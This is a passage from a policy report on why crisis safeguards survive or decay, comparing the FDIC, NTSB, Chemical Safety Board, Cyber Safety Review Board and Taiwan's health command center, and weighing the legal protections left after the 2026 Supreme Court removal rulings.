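The American Bankers Association fought deposit insurance in 1933 because large, sound banks expected to pay for the mistakes of weaker ones. Small banks liked it because it made their customers' savings as safe as those in a big city bank. The industry as a whole has long since come to support it. In 2025, mid-sized banks were asking Congress to expand the insurance, which banks pay for, to cover some business accounts for up to $10 million.

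| Period | Bank failures | Effect on the fund | How the FDIC recovered the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1994 | More than 1,600, including banks it rescued | About $7 billion in deficit at the end of 1991 | Congress let it borrow up to $30 billion and tied premiums to each bank's risk |
| 2008–2013 | Nearly 500 | About $21 billion in deficit at the end of 2009 | Banks paid three years of premiums in advance, about $46 billion |
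| 2023 | Five, including SVB, Signature and First Republic | Large losses, but no deficit | Extra charge, mainly on large banks, for protecting uninsured deposits |

The FDIC kept paying insured depositors even when its fund was in deficit. But in 2023 its insurance could not stop the run on Silicon Valley Bank, because most of the bank's deposits were above the limit.

The FDIC has also decayed at times. From 1996 to 2006 most banks paid no premiums, because Congress had largely barred the FDIC from charging healthy banks while the fund was above its target. Its staff fell from well over 10,000 in the early 1990s to about 4,500 in 2007. Much of that decline was reasonable, since the earlier crisis was over. When banks began failing again, the FDIC expanded to more than 8,000 employees by 2010. It could hire that fast because its board sets the agency's budget and funds it from premiums.

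Staffing has become a problem again. In its 2023 review of Signature Bank, the FDIC reported that since 2020 about 40% of its large-bank examination posts in the New York region had been vacant or filled temporarily. In early 2025 it withdrew job offers to more than 200 new examiners. That April, Reuters reported that the agency planned to cut about 1,250 jobs, a fifth of its workforce. That would leave about 5,000 people, not far above its 2007 low.

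Bank failures rose from three in 2007 to 157 in 2010, so an FDIC staff of 5,000 may be enough while few banks fail but might not be in a crisis. Independent income hasn't stopped the FDIC's own leaders from planning to shrink it, and the same is true at the CFPB.

### How the NTSB works

Congress tried several arrangements for investigating air accidents before settling on the present one. Democracy Forward's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2025), a court brief for a dismissed board member, traces the history back to 1926, when the Commerce Department was given responsibility for investigations. In 1938 Congress created an Air Safety Board to investigate independently, but President Roosevelt merged it into another body two years later. In 1966 Congress established the NTSB inside the new Department of Transportation, and the board began work in 1967.

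The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft makers, so the board was often judging a sister agency. In 1972 a DC-10 airliner lost a cargo door over Ontario and landed safely. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the FAA settled for voluntary repairs by the manufacturer. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

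Later that year, Congress passed an act moving the board out of the department. In it, Congress declared that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the rest of the government. But Congress did not let the board give orders, so the FAA can still reject its advice, although the department has to reply in writing.

An investigation starts with a small team of NTSB specialists at the site. They invite the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and the FAA to join as "parties" and supply engineers who know the equipment. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers. They help collect the facts and can propose conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis alone. In major cases the board members then vote in public on the probable cause and the recommendations.

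This system lets an agency of about 400 people investigate almost any kind of vehicle. It also gives companies a reason to value the board, because their engineers learn early what went wrong and can fix it before the report comes out. But it means a manufacturer helps examine its own product. RAND researchers hired by the board to review its methods warned about this conflict of interest in 1999. The law reduces the temptation to hide things by barring the use of the board's accident reports as evidence in civil lawsuits.

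The NTSB always has accidents to investigate. It has investigated about 153,000 US aviation accidents and incidents since 1967 and issued 15,682 safety recommendations, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). It takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year. Most are small accidents that get little national attention, but they keep investigators in practice for major ones.

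Congress has funded the board steadily. Its appropriation rose from $56.8 million in 2000 to $145 million in 2025, an increase of roughly a third after inflation, and fell in only three of those 25 years. The board now costs about 43 cents per American, so cutting it would save little. Members of Congress also fly often, which gives them a personal interest in the board's work.

The board's weakness as a regulator probably also helps it last. An airline that disagrees with the NTSB can ignore its recommendation, though this does some damage to the airline's reputation, while a bank that loses an argument with the CFPB may have to pay its customers millions. Companies therefore have much less reason to campaign against the board than against the CFPB, but they also have less reason to do as the board asks. In September 2025, 1,143 of its recommendations were still open.

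### Is the NTSB still independent?

The board has five members, with no more than three from one party. They serve staggered five-year terms, and the 1974 act let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

On May 5, 2025, the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the NTSB's vice chair, with more than 18 months left in his term. The one-sentence email gave no reason. The Senate had confirmed Brown unanimously. It approved his replacement, the American Airlines executive John DeLeeuw, 50 to 45 on party lines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026).

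Todd Inman, a Republican member of the NTSB, lost his job in March 2026. The White House accused him of drinking on the job, harassing staff, misusing government resources and missing at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied all of it and called his removal a "political hit job" (Funk, 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*). He had been the lead board member at the scene of the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people. If the accusations are true, they might have justified his dismissal even under the old standard, but the White House has not had to prove them.

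Brown sued. His lawyers argued that Congress could protect NTSB members because they hold so little executive power. The board neither writes nor enforces safety regulations. It hears appeals from pilots and others who have lost a license, but the lawyers estimated that this takes only about 2% of its budget.

Their case became much harder in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). On October 31, Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed Brown's lawsuit, holding that Congress can't shield NTSB members from removal because they wield executive power (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Brown v. Trump*). She also dismissed his claim of unequal treatment, but without prejudice, so he could bring it again.

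The board is also short of members. Vice Chairman Michael Graham announced in August that he would retire on October 2, about three months after the Senate confirmed him for another term. The NTSB (2026) gave no reason. His departure would leave Jennifer Homendy (the chair), Thomas Chapman and DeLeeuw, unless the Senate had confirmed someone else by then. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that the law requires at least three members for the board to carry out its duties. With only three, a president could halt the board's decisions by dismissing one. Chapman's term ran out at the end of 2023 and DeLeeuw's ends on December 31, 2026, though both can stay until someone replaces them.

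So far the board's work has suffered much less than its legal position. During the cuts of 2025, Homendy told a House hearing that the agency had kept its staff, according to Ewing in the aviation magazine Flying. It had 427 employees then, but by that September retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze had reduced the number to 416, about 7% below its 2024 level. The administration exempted some of the board's vacancies from the freeze, however, and President Trump's 2027 budget request would pay for 445 people.

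Homendy has also continued to criticize other parts of the government. In March 2025 she faulted the FAA for failing to act on records of more than 15,000 close approaches between planes and helicopters near Washington's Reagan airport. That December, seven months after Brown's dismissal, she objected to a section of the annual defense bill that she thought would make military flights there less safe. In July 2026 she publicly pressed Congress to end a standoff over aviation safety legislation (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

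Supporters of presidential control can fairly point out that nobody has linked either dismissal to a finding the White House disliked. Elected presidents also answer for aviation safety, and career staff do most of the investigating. Democracy Forward, whose lawyers represent Brown, argues that Congress made the board independent so that expertise and evidence would drive its investigations.

The main risk is to future investigations. A member who is about to blame the FAA or the Army for a crash now knows that the president can fire them that evening without giving a reason. The effect would be hard to detect, because it might be a milder sentence in a report or a recommendation that nobody makes. The NTSB remains separate from the transport department and its chair speaks freely, but its independence from the White House now depends on the president's restraint.

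### Two boards on the same model

Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board in 1990, after several deadly accidents at chemical plants, and modeled it on the NTSB. Like the NTSB, it has five seats, five-year terms and, at least on paper, legal limits on removing members. It investigates and recommends but can't regulate, and it depends on annual appropriations. The two boards have had very different histories despite their nearly identical legal design.

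The Chemical Safety Board had no money to start work until 1998. President Trump proposed closing it in every budget of his first term and again for fiscal year 2026, and Congress kept it each time. His administration argued that it duplicates the work of the environmental and workplace safety agencies. Those agencies do investigate chemical accidents, but mainly to find out whether a company broke their rules. They are less likely to ask whether the rules themselves were at fault.

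The chemical board differs from the NTSB most obviously in its workload. It has a budget of about $14 million and usually opens only a few investigations a year. The people most at risk, plant workers and their neighbors, are a much smaller group than the traveling public. Some unions and parts of the chemical industry have defended the board, which helps explain why it still exists.

The board has also given its critics stronger arguments. Quarrels among its leaders led its chair to resign under pressure in 2015. From May 2020 it had just one member for more than a year and a half, and unfinished investigations piled up until new members later cleared the backlog. Poor performance may have made the board vulnerable, but repeated threats to close it can't have helped it recruit or keep good investigators.

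The Cyber Safety Review Board had much less authority and staff. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, after Russian hackers had used SolarWinds software to break into federal agencies. It began work in February 2022 as a part-time panel of government officials and private-sector security experts. It had no power to demand documents and no investigators of its own, so staff at the government's cybersecurity agency did much of the work.

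The Cyber Safety Review Board published three reviews in about three years. It never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, although Biden's order made that its first assignment. Its most important report, in 2024, found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into government email accounts and criticized the company's security culture. The report showed that a panel without legal powers can still embarrass a large company.

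In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members, along with those of the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The board was still reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. The Biden administration had asked Congress to put the board into law, but Congress had not, so the department could end the board's work with a memo.

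Critics reasonably complained that some of the board's members worked for competitors of the firms under review, and that part-time experts are a poor substitute for trained investigators. These problems are reasons to rebuild such a body with a proper staff, but they don't explain why the administration stopped an unfinished investigation into one of the most serious intrusions on record. The administration dismissed every advisory committee in the department, so its decision probably had little to do with how well this one worked.

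### Taiwan's command center

Taiwan's National Health Command Center is the best example of a pandemic institution that lasted until its country needed it. SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, reached Taiwan in 2003. Hospitals and officials handled it badly at first, and one Taipei hospital had to lock staff and patients inside together. Afterward Taiwan strengthened its infectious disease law, and in 2004 it opened the center as a permanent facility inside its disease control agency.

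The permanent center gathers information and gives officials from different ministries a place to work together. When a serious outbreak threatens, the government activates a temporary epidemic command under the same law, with authority to coordinate the ministries. This separation keeps peacetime costs down and settles in advance who will be in charge.

In January 2020, Taiwan's government activated the epidemic command a day before the country confirmed its first COVID-19 case. Officials screened travelers, matched health insurance records with travel histories, and took control of the mask supply. Taiwan, which has more than 23 million people, recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020.

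Taiwan's early success had other causes besides the command center. Taiwan is an island that could close its borders, and many of its people already wore masks when they were ill. The success didn't last through the whole pandemic. Most people were still unvaccinated when an outbreak began in May 2021, and the virus eventually spread widely, as it did almost everywhere.

The center's survival is still remarkable compared with the American record. It lasted through changes of ruling party in 2008 and 2016, either of which might have ended a similar White House office. Two differences probably mattered most. The center belonged to a permanent health agency rather than a president's personal staff, so a new president didn't have to decide whether to keep it. Taiwan also kept using its emergency system, for the H1N1 flu in 2009, a bird flu in China in 2013 and Zika in 2016.

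Memory of SARS may also have helped. Taiwan lies close to where several new diseases have appeared, and China has kept it out of the World Health Organization for most of the time since then. Taiwanese officials had good reason to expect another outbreak and to doubt that they would get much help.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares these institutions, and the American pandemic office OPPR, on six factors that may help an institution last. Some entries are judgments that others might make differently.

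| Possible cause | FDIC | NTSB | Chemical Safety Board | Cyber Safety Review Board | Taiwan's center | OPPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constituency outside government | Very large: depositors | Large: travelers, victims' families, pilots | Small: plant workers and neighbors | Very small | A public that remembered SARS | Very small |
| Constant use | Yes | Yes | A few cases a year | Three reviews | Every few years | Bird flu only |
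| Narrow task | Fairly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Money | Bank premiums | Annual appropriations | Annual appropriations | None of its own | Health agency's budget | No secure budget |
| Statute | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Industry support | Strong, after early opposition | Fairly strong | Mixed | Mixed | Little role | Little role |
| Result | Working, with a planned staff cut | Working, without removal protection | Working, under repeated threat | Disbanded after three years | Ready in 2020 | Emptied |

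These cases are most useful for ruling out explanations of why institutions last. The NTSB shows that an agency can last on annual appropriations. OPPR shows that a statute isn't enough to keep an office staffed. The Cyber Safety Review Board had a narrow task and still didn't last.

Finding the causes that do matter is much harder. Six causes that are each either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only six cases. The causes also tend to occur together. The FDIC has a huge constituency, constant work, its own income and industry support, so its survival doesn't show which of these it needed. The closest to a fair comparison is between the two boards that investigate accidents under nearly the same law. It suggests that a large caseload and a broad constituency matter, but the boards also differed in how well they were managed.

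Of the factors in the table, frequent use best matches which institutions lasted. It keeps staff trained and helps people notice quickly if the work stops. The causation could partly run the other way, since the Chemical Safety Board might take more cases if it had more money. This is less of a problem for the NTSB, which must investigate every civil aviation accident and can't influence how many planes crash.

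Another problem is that the FDIC and the NTSB are famous partly because they survived. The same kind of selection bias spoiled Kaufman's early count of government agencies. At the average closure rate in Carpenter and Lewis's data, about 12 agencies in 100 would reach the NTSB's age with no special advantage, and about three in 100 would reach the FDIC's. Any two old agencies will have something in common, so the features these two share may not explain why they lasted.

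Forgotten institutions with the same features help test whether those features explain why others lasted. Eight states set up deposit guarantee schemes between 1907 and 1917, and all had failed by 1930. The Air Safety Board, set up by statute in 1938, was independent and had a narrow task, but it lasted two years.

The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation is an even closer match for the FDIC. Congress created it in 1934 to insure deposits at savings and loan associations, which mostly made home loans. Like the FDIC, it had a statute, premiums, a promise anyone could understand and an industry that wanted it. By 1987 it was insolvent, partly because regulators had let failing lenders stay open and take bigger risks with insured money. The industry then lobbied Congress to limit the insurer's new funding, since a well-funded insurer could close more failing lenders. Congress abolished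 it in 1989, and the cleanup cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

Industry support can keep an institution in existence while making it less effective. The deposit guarantee survived because Congress moved it to the FDIC. Depositors needed their savings insured and had little reason to care which agency did it.

An office for rare emergencies can work on smaller problems between them, as Taiwan's center did. That may be necessary for it to last, but it isn't always enough, since OPPR's work on bird flu didn't save it.

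## Which legal protections can still keep an office working?

Since June 2026, Congress has had few ways to stop a president from replacing an agency's leaders. Most of the remaining protections are better at stopping an agency from acting than at making it act. The most useful is a specific legal duty that someone can go to court to enforce when officials ignore it. The CFPB had this protection, but OPPR, the White House pandemic office, has legal duties that possibly nobody could enforce.

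### Removal protection

For most of the past century, Congress protected agencies from presidents mainly by limiting when a president could dismiss their leaders. It put several commissioners in charge, gave them fixed terms and allowed removal only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. Its authority to do this rested on the 1935 Supreme Court case *Humphrey's Executor*. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. The Court ruled the firing unlawful because the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial and used none of the president's executive power.

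The law firm Paul, Weiss describes how later rulings narrowed that exception. The table lists the main cases.

| Year | Case | Official | Could the president dismiss the official without a stated cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | *Myers* | A postmaster | Yes |
| 1935 | *Humphrey's Executor* | FTC commissioner | No |
| 1958 | *Wiener* | Member of the War Claims Commission | No |
| 2020 | *Seila Law* | Director of the CFPB | Yes |
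| 2021 | *Collins* | Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency | Yes |
| 2026 | *Slaughter* | FTC commissioner | Yes |
| 2026 | *Cook* | Federal Reserve governor | No |

In *Seila Law*, the Supreme Court objected to giving so much power to a single director whom the president could not freely dismiss. It struck out the director's protection from removal and left the rest of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in place. That ruling let President Trump fire Rohit Chopra in February 2025 and put Russell Vought in charge. Under the original law, Chopra could have stayed until October 2026, but Kathleen Kraninger, whom Trump appointed in 2018, could also have stayed until December 2023. Removal protection helps a safeguard survive a change of president only if the person already in the post wants it to work.

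Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices sided with Trump and overruled *Humphrey's*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who has to rely on subordinates to carry out the laws and can be responsible for their work only if he can dismiss them. Roberts found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress accepted that the president could remove the heads of the departments it was creating. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and Roberts considered all of this executive power.

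The majority also thought its rule was better for voters, who know whom to blame when one person controls the executive branch. Roberts added that commissioners shielded from the president aren't free of politics, because they tend to depend more on Congress. He saw no clear limit to the opposing view, since a Congress that could protect the FTC's leaders could also protect those of the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department.

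Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered for the three dissenters that no clause of the Constitution settles the question. Congress had created dozens of agencies in reliance on the 1935 ruling, with little objection from more than a dozen presidents. Those presidents could already influence such agencies through the budget and their choice of chair. She also warned that other protections would fail along with this one. A law can reserve seats for both parties or set fixed terms, but a president who can fire at will can dismiss everyone from the other party, as Trump did at the FTC, and can cut any term short.

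Sotomayor's practical warning seems more relevant to crisis safeguards than the majority's point about blame, since few voters noticed when OPPR lost its staff. The majority's argument works better for an agency like the FTC, whose decisions companies and reporters follow closely.

Congress could respond by taking powers back from agencies. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, pointed out that a president would probably veto such a bill. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to recover powers it had given away by a simple majority. This approach would also not help a safeguard that depends on those powers.

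The Supreme Court left open whether Congress can still protect the members of bodies that only investigate and inform. A trial judge has since ruled that NTSB members hold executive power and have no such protection.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors. Trump had tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts wrote that Cook had a right to know the charges and answer them before being fired, and that a social media post telling her to resign was not enough. She could stay in office while her lawsuit continued.

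The administration had not challenged the protection itself, but Justice Clarence Thomas did in dissent. Roberts replied that Congress had chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and left both largely outside the president's control. The president appointed only five of the second bank's 25 directors. The founders feared that even a suspicion of political meddling would damage a national bank's credit. Roberts saw the Fed as part of that tradition because its design keeps politicians away from monetary policy.

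Thomas objected that the early banks had not regulated anyone and that the modern Fed is far more powerful. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who also dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the day's two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). She had a point, since the Fed writes binding rules for banks and punishes violations, much as the FTC does with other companies. The majority accepted the Fed's existing enforcement powers but did not suggest that Congress could add powers with little connection to monetary policy. Congress therefore probably can't protect an unrelated safeguard by moving it into the Fed.

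The ruling left open whether Trump could remove Cook, because he could try again after giving her a proper hearing. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports that he promised to take "appropriate action immediately". The protection also does not stop the Fed's own leaders from weakening its safeguards. Michelle Bowman could cut the supervision division without anyone firing a governor.

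### Quorums, supermajorities and confirmation

Congress can still set rules for how an agency makes decisions. A quorum rule stops a board from acting when it has too few members, and a supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority of votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests both as ways to limit a president's control. If a five-member board has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and every decision needs four votes, at least one minority member has to agree.

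The president could get around this by firing the two minority members. If the rule requires four votes however many members remain, the board can't decide anything until the Senate confirms someone new. If it requires only four-fifths of the remaining members, the president's three allies can pass anything they agree on. Under the stricter rule, the firings would hinder a president who wants to use the board but help one who wants it to stop working. After Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lost its quorum and could not decide cases for most of that year.

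Senate confirmation gives lawmakers some influence over whom a president chooses, but they can't make him nominate anyone. If an agency has a single head, the president can usually appoint an acting one instead. Federal law typically limits acting officials to 210 days, but they can stay longer while a nomination is pending. In November 2025 the White House nominated Stuart Levenbach, a budget official, to run the CFPB, which let Vought remain as acting director. This tactic carries some legal risk, because a court can cancel the decisions of an acting official who has no right to the post.

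Presidents generally can't appoint acting members to independent boards, so the Senate has more control over who serves on them. The president appoints the head of OPPR without a Senate vote.

### Duties, reports and procedures

When a statute says that an official "shall" do something, a court can order the agency to do it. In 2004 the Supreme Court limited such orders to specific actions that the law requires. A judge could order an official to publish guidelines that were due by a certain date, but probably not to coordinate preparedness well. A president can also comply by having officials do the minimum. Vought met the court orders against him by making small funding requests, but the CFPB still did much less than before.

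Reporting duties are easy to impose and easy to neglect. If a report such as the one OPPR owes Congress every two years is late or empty, lawmakers can hold a hearing or threaten to cut funding for something the president wants, but they can seldom get help from a court. The duty is stronger when the law requires the government to give information to the public. In 1998 the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue for information they believed election law required a lobbying group to disclose.

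Procedural laws protect rules better than they protect offices. A regulator that wants to repeal a rule normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned such general requirements. These requirements can delay a rollback by months or years, though officials may stop enforcing the rule in the meantime.

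### Money that Congress has already granted

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 generally forbids a president to withhold money that Congress has appropriated. A president who asks Congress to cancel the spending can withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session, but must release it if Congress does not agree.

In August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid. He asked so late that money due to expire on September 30 would lapse before the end of the 45 days that the 1974 Impoundment Control Act gives Congress to consider such a request. GAO considers this tactic illegal. That September, the Supreme Court let him keep about $4 billion frozen, saying in a preliminary order that the act probably barred the aid groups' lawsuit. The act does let the head of GAO sue, but GAO has almost never used that power.

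A president who withholds money faces mostly political consequences, because senators from the other party have less reason to help pass a spending bill if he might not spend the money. The act protects only money that Congress has granted for a particular purpose, so it could do little for OPPR, which had no such money.

### Civil-service protection

The government can fire most career employees only for a stated reason and after notice, and they can appeal. A president can still remove them by abolishing their positions, which normally requires 60 days' notice and severance pay, or by reclassifying the positions so that the protection no longer applies. In his *Slaughter* opinion, Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that reclassified "tens of thousands" of positions as policy jobs. The board that hears employees' appeals is also less independent than it was, because the president can now probably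 fire its members at will.

The *Slaughter* ruling might weaken the protection further. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, found it notable that the majority made no exception for civil servants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss considers the question unresolved.

Civil-service law protects an employee's job, but even at full strength it doesn't require anyone to replace an employee who leaves. OPPR emptied even though its borrowed staff kept their jobs.

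### Who can sue

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. Plaintiffs have to show that they have suffered a real harm or soon will, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it. Objecting that the government is breaking the law isn't enough, because every citizen could say the same.

Staff could show that they would lose their jobs if the CFPB ran out of money, and states and community groups could show that they would lose services they relied on. The remedy was also simple, because a judge only had to order one official to request the money.

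An empty pandemic office harms people mainly by making the next outbreak, whenever it comes, more dangerous for everyone. Courts usually require a harm that has already happened, or is about to happen, to someone in particular. A state could argue that it lost federal help during an outbreak, but it would have to show what OPPR would have done and what difference that would have made. Former officials still disagree about what the directorate that closed in 2018 would have done and whether it would have mattered.

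Other possible plaintiffs have similar problems. OPPR's former staff had not lost their jobs, and a 1997 Supreme Court ruling usually stops individual members of Congress from suing over a loss of legislative power. A watchdog group can sue if OPPR refuses a request for records, but it would win only documents.

Even if a state convinced a judge that it had standing, judges are very reluctant to give orders to a president personally. OPPR's law also doesn't set a minimum number of staff, so the White House could probably comply with an order by naming one official, as it did in July 2026. A court might be more willing to hear the case during a severe outbreak, when the harm was no longer hypothetical, but an order to hire people would then come too late to help much.

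### What strong protection costs

Rules that require agreement between the political parties can produce deadlock. The Federal Election Commission needs four votes from its six members, and no party may hold more than three seats, so it often splits evenly and does nothing. The Congressional Research Service warns that supermajority rules could slow an agency or leave it unable to act. Either could do more harm than presidential control in an office that has to respond to a bank run or an outbreak within days.

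Detailed duties are easier to enforce, but officials have to keep performing them after they stop being useful, until Congress changes the law. In a small office, a report that nobody reads can take up a good part of someone's year.

Strong protection also makes an agency harder for voters to redirect. In 1932 voters chose a president who promised a New Deal, but Humphrey could still vote against it at the FTC. Cook's term runs until 2038, so she could vote on bank rules under the winners of the next three presidential elections. Supporters of an independent central bank accept this because a president is tempted to push for lower interest rates before an election. It is harder to accept for an office that advises on closing schools or requiring vaccines, where voters may reasonably want a new president to change course.

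## When is loosening a safeguard a sound correction?

A law that made every change difficult would keep bad safeguards along with good ones. Crises are too rare for experience to show whether a particular safeguard is good, so the best guide is how officials decided to loosen it. Loosening is most likely to be sound if they measured the danger again, had something else in place to deal with it, could restore the safeguard in time, and let people without a stake in the result check their reasoning. The 2018 bank law partly meets these conditions, while the 2025 emptying of OPPR, the White House pandemic office, meets almost none of them.

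### The case for loosening

Laws written in a panic are often badly aimed. Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) that legislators have to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they use proposals that advocates had already prepared, often for a different problem. After accounting scandals at several large companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required public companies to report on their internal controls and have an auditor check the report. Congress copied this requirement from a 1991 law for banks. According to Romano, nobody analyzed what it would cost companies of different sizes, and Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest.

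Dodd-Frank ran to 848 pages, compared with 37 for the Banking Act of 1933, and called for 400 new rules. It aimed partly to make trading in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) safer by sending more trades through central clearing. Romano reports that this created a new risk for pension funds because of how the clearing system handled their collateral. Congress also left Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac out of the act, despite the size of their rescue.

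Her argument is more convincing for Sarbanes-Oxley than for bank capital, which she accepts had some connection to the 2008 crisis. Specialists spent years on the earlier international capital rules, she points out, and those rules still encouraged banks around the world to buy mortgage securities, so haste can't be the whole problem. If even experts can't predict where the next danger will come from, simple rules with a wide margin for error could be as justified as looser ones.

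Compliance also costs small firms proportionally more, because a bank with 20 employees and a bank with 2,000 may each need someone to read the same new rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* found that in 2014 compliance made up 8.7% of noninterest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets, but 2.9% at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) used ten years of surveys by the state bank supervisors' association and found that the smallest quarter of banks attributed 11% to 15.5% of their personnel costs to compliance, depending on the year, and the largest quarter 5.6% to 9.6%. Bankers supplied these estimates, and only about one community bank in ten took part.

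Dodd-Frank's share of the burden is harder to estimate. *Costs of Compliance With the Dodd-Frank Act* (Hogan 2019) summarizes a study by Hogan and Scott Burns, which estimated that banks' noninterest expenses rose by about $64.5 billion a year after 2010, with larger percentage increases at small banks. But about $12 billion of that was extra legal fees at large banks, which were also fighting lawsuits over their old mortgage business. In an AIER article, Burns acknowledges that two earlier studies found much smaller effects. A 2014 article for the Richmond Fed concluded that the increase was too small to have a big effect on profits, and GAO reported in 2015 that these expenses had fallen or stayed flat.

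The evidence that small banks carry a heavier burden is good, but it has little bearing on the most disputed part of the 2018 law. In Siems's surveys, a bank with $1 billion in assets was always in the largest size group, while SVB had more than $200 billion when it failed.

Barney Frank, the Democratic congressman who co-wrote Dodd-Frank, also supported a higher threshold. In 2016 he called the $50 billion line a mistake and suggested $125 billion, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Dodd-Frank Author*. PYMNTS's *Dodd-Frank Co-Author Believes The Bill Will Survive* reports that he would have voted against the easing bill but could live with the Senate's version. He considered its $250 billion threshold a mistake, "but not a terrible one", and wanted a lower figure that rose with inflation.

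Frank had a stake in the question. By 2016 he was a director of Signature Bank, which was growing toward $50 billion in assets, and he was still on its board when regulators closed it in March 2023, according to his obituary in Carrier Management (2026). He denied that the 2018 law had weakened oversight of the bank and blamed cryptocurrency for its failure, according to Angry Bear's *Barney Frank Disagrees with Senator Elizabeth Warren* (2023). His own threshold would have automatically brought SVB under the stricter standards before it failed, but it would not have covered Signature, which had about $110 billion in assets at the end.

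### A safeguard that deserved to go

In 1933 Congress banned interest on demand deposits, which are mostly checking accounts, and told the Fed to cap the rates banks could pay on savings. Many officials believed that banks in the 1920s had competed for deposits by offering high rates, then made risky investments to pay for them. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) notes that historians have since questioned this focus on deposit rates. Other weaknesses also mattered, such as limits on branches that left most banks dependent on a narrow range of business.

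The caps on deposit interest did little harm while market rates were low. In 1936 banks could pay up to 2.5% on savings, and Treasury bills paid less than 0.25%. By 1966 the bills paid nearly 5%, and savers had a reason to take their money elsewhere. Savings institutions then ran short of money for mortgages. Banks offered free toasters and umbrellas in place of higher interest, and money market funds grew quickly by paying the market rate. Regulators set looser limits for large deposits, so the caps hurt small savers most.

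In 1972 a presidential commission recommended gradually ending the caps, and Fed officials came to support the idea. Small banks, savings institutions, builders, real estate agents and unions mostly objected, because the caps helped the lenders that financed housing. Congress voted in 1980 to phase them out by 1986. The ban on interest for business checking accounts, which dated from an earlier crisis, lasted until Dodd-Frank ended it in 2011.

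Few economists would bring back the caps on deposit interest rates, but removing them was risky because savings and loan associations held old mortgages at low fixed rates, and paying more for deposits added to their losses. In 1982 Congress sped up the removal and gave these lenders more freedom to invest outside mortgages, several years before the industry collapsed. Congress was right to end the caps, but it should first have made sure that supervisors could deal with the weakest lenders.

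### The case that loosening is erosion

When a rule is loosened, the firms it covers soon get most of the gains, while the losses are rare and fall on many other people. If a bank replaces some of its capital with borrowed money, its shareholders earn a higher return in an ordinary year. If the bank fails, they lose only what they invested, and the deposit insurance fund, other banks and the bank's borrowers bear much of the rest. Because the bank would not pay the full cost of its own failure, a banker can sincerely believe that a rule is wasteful.

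The danger is also easy to miss when officials loosen rules in small steps. Suppose they take ten steps, and each raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion crisis by 0.1 percentage points. Each step then adds an expected cost of $100 million a year. The benefits of a step might justify that cost, but an increase of 0.1 points is too small to measure, so officials may treat it as zero. If they do, the ten steps together add an expected cost of $1 billion a year that nobody has weighed against the benefits.

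The case for loosening one safeguard can also depend on others staying in place. Regulators defended the looser leverage ratio of November 2025 partly by pointing to the risk-based rules, and four months later they proposed to loosen some of those too.

The danger of loosening a safeguard can look small in an official estimate, as it did for the 2018 law. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates how bills would affect the federal budget. Its *S. 2155, Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* (2018) put the bill's cost at $671 million over ten years. The higher threshold accounted for $460 million of that, mostly because banks with less than $250 billion in assets would stop paying fees for their supervision. CBO expected banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets to become more likely to fail, but put the added net cost to the FDIC at only $28 million.

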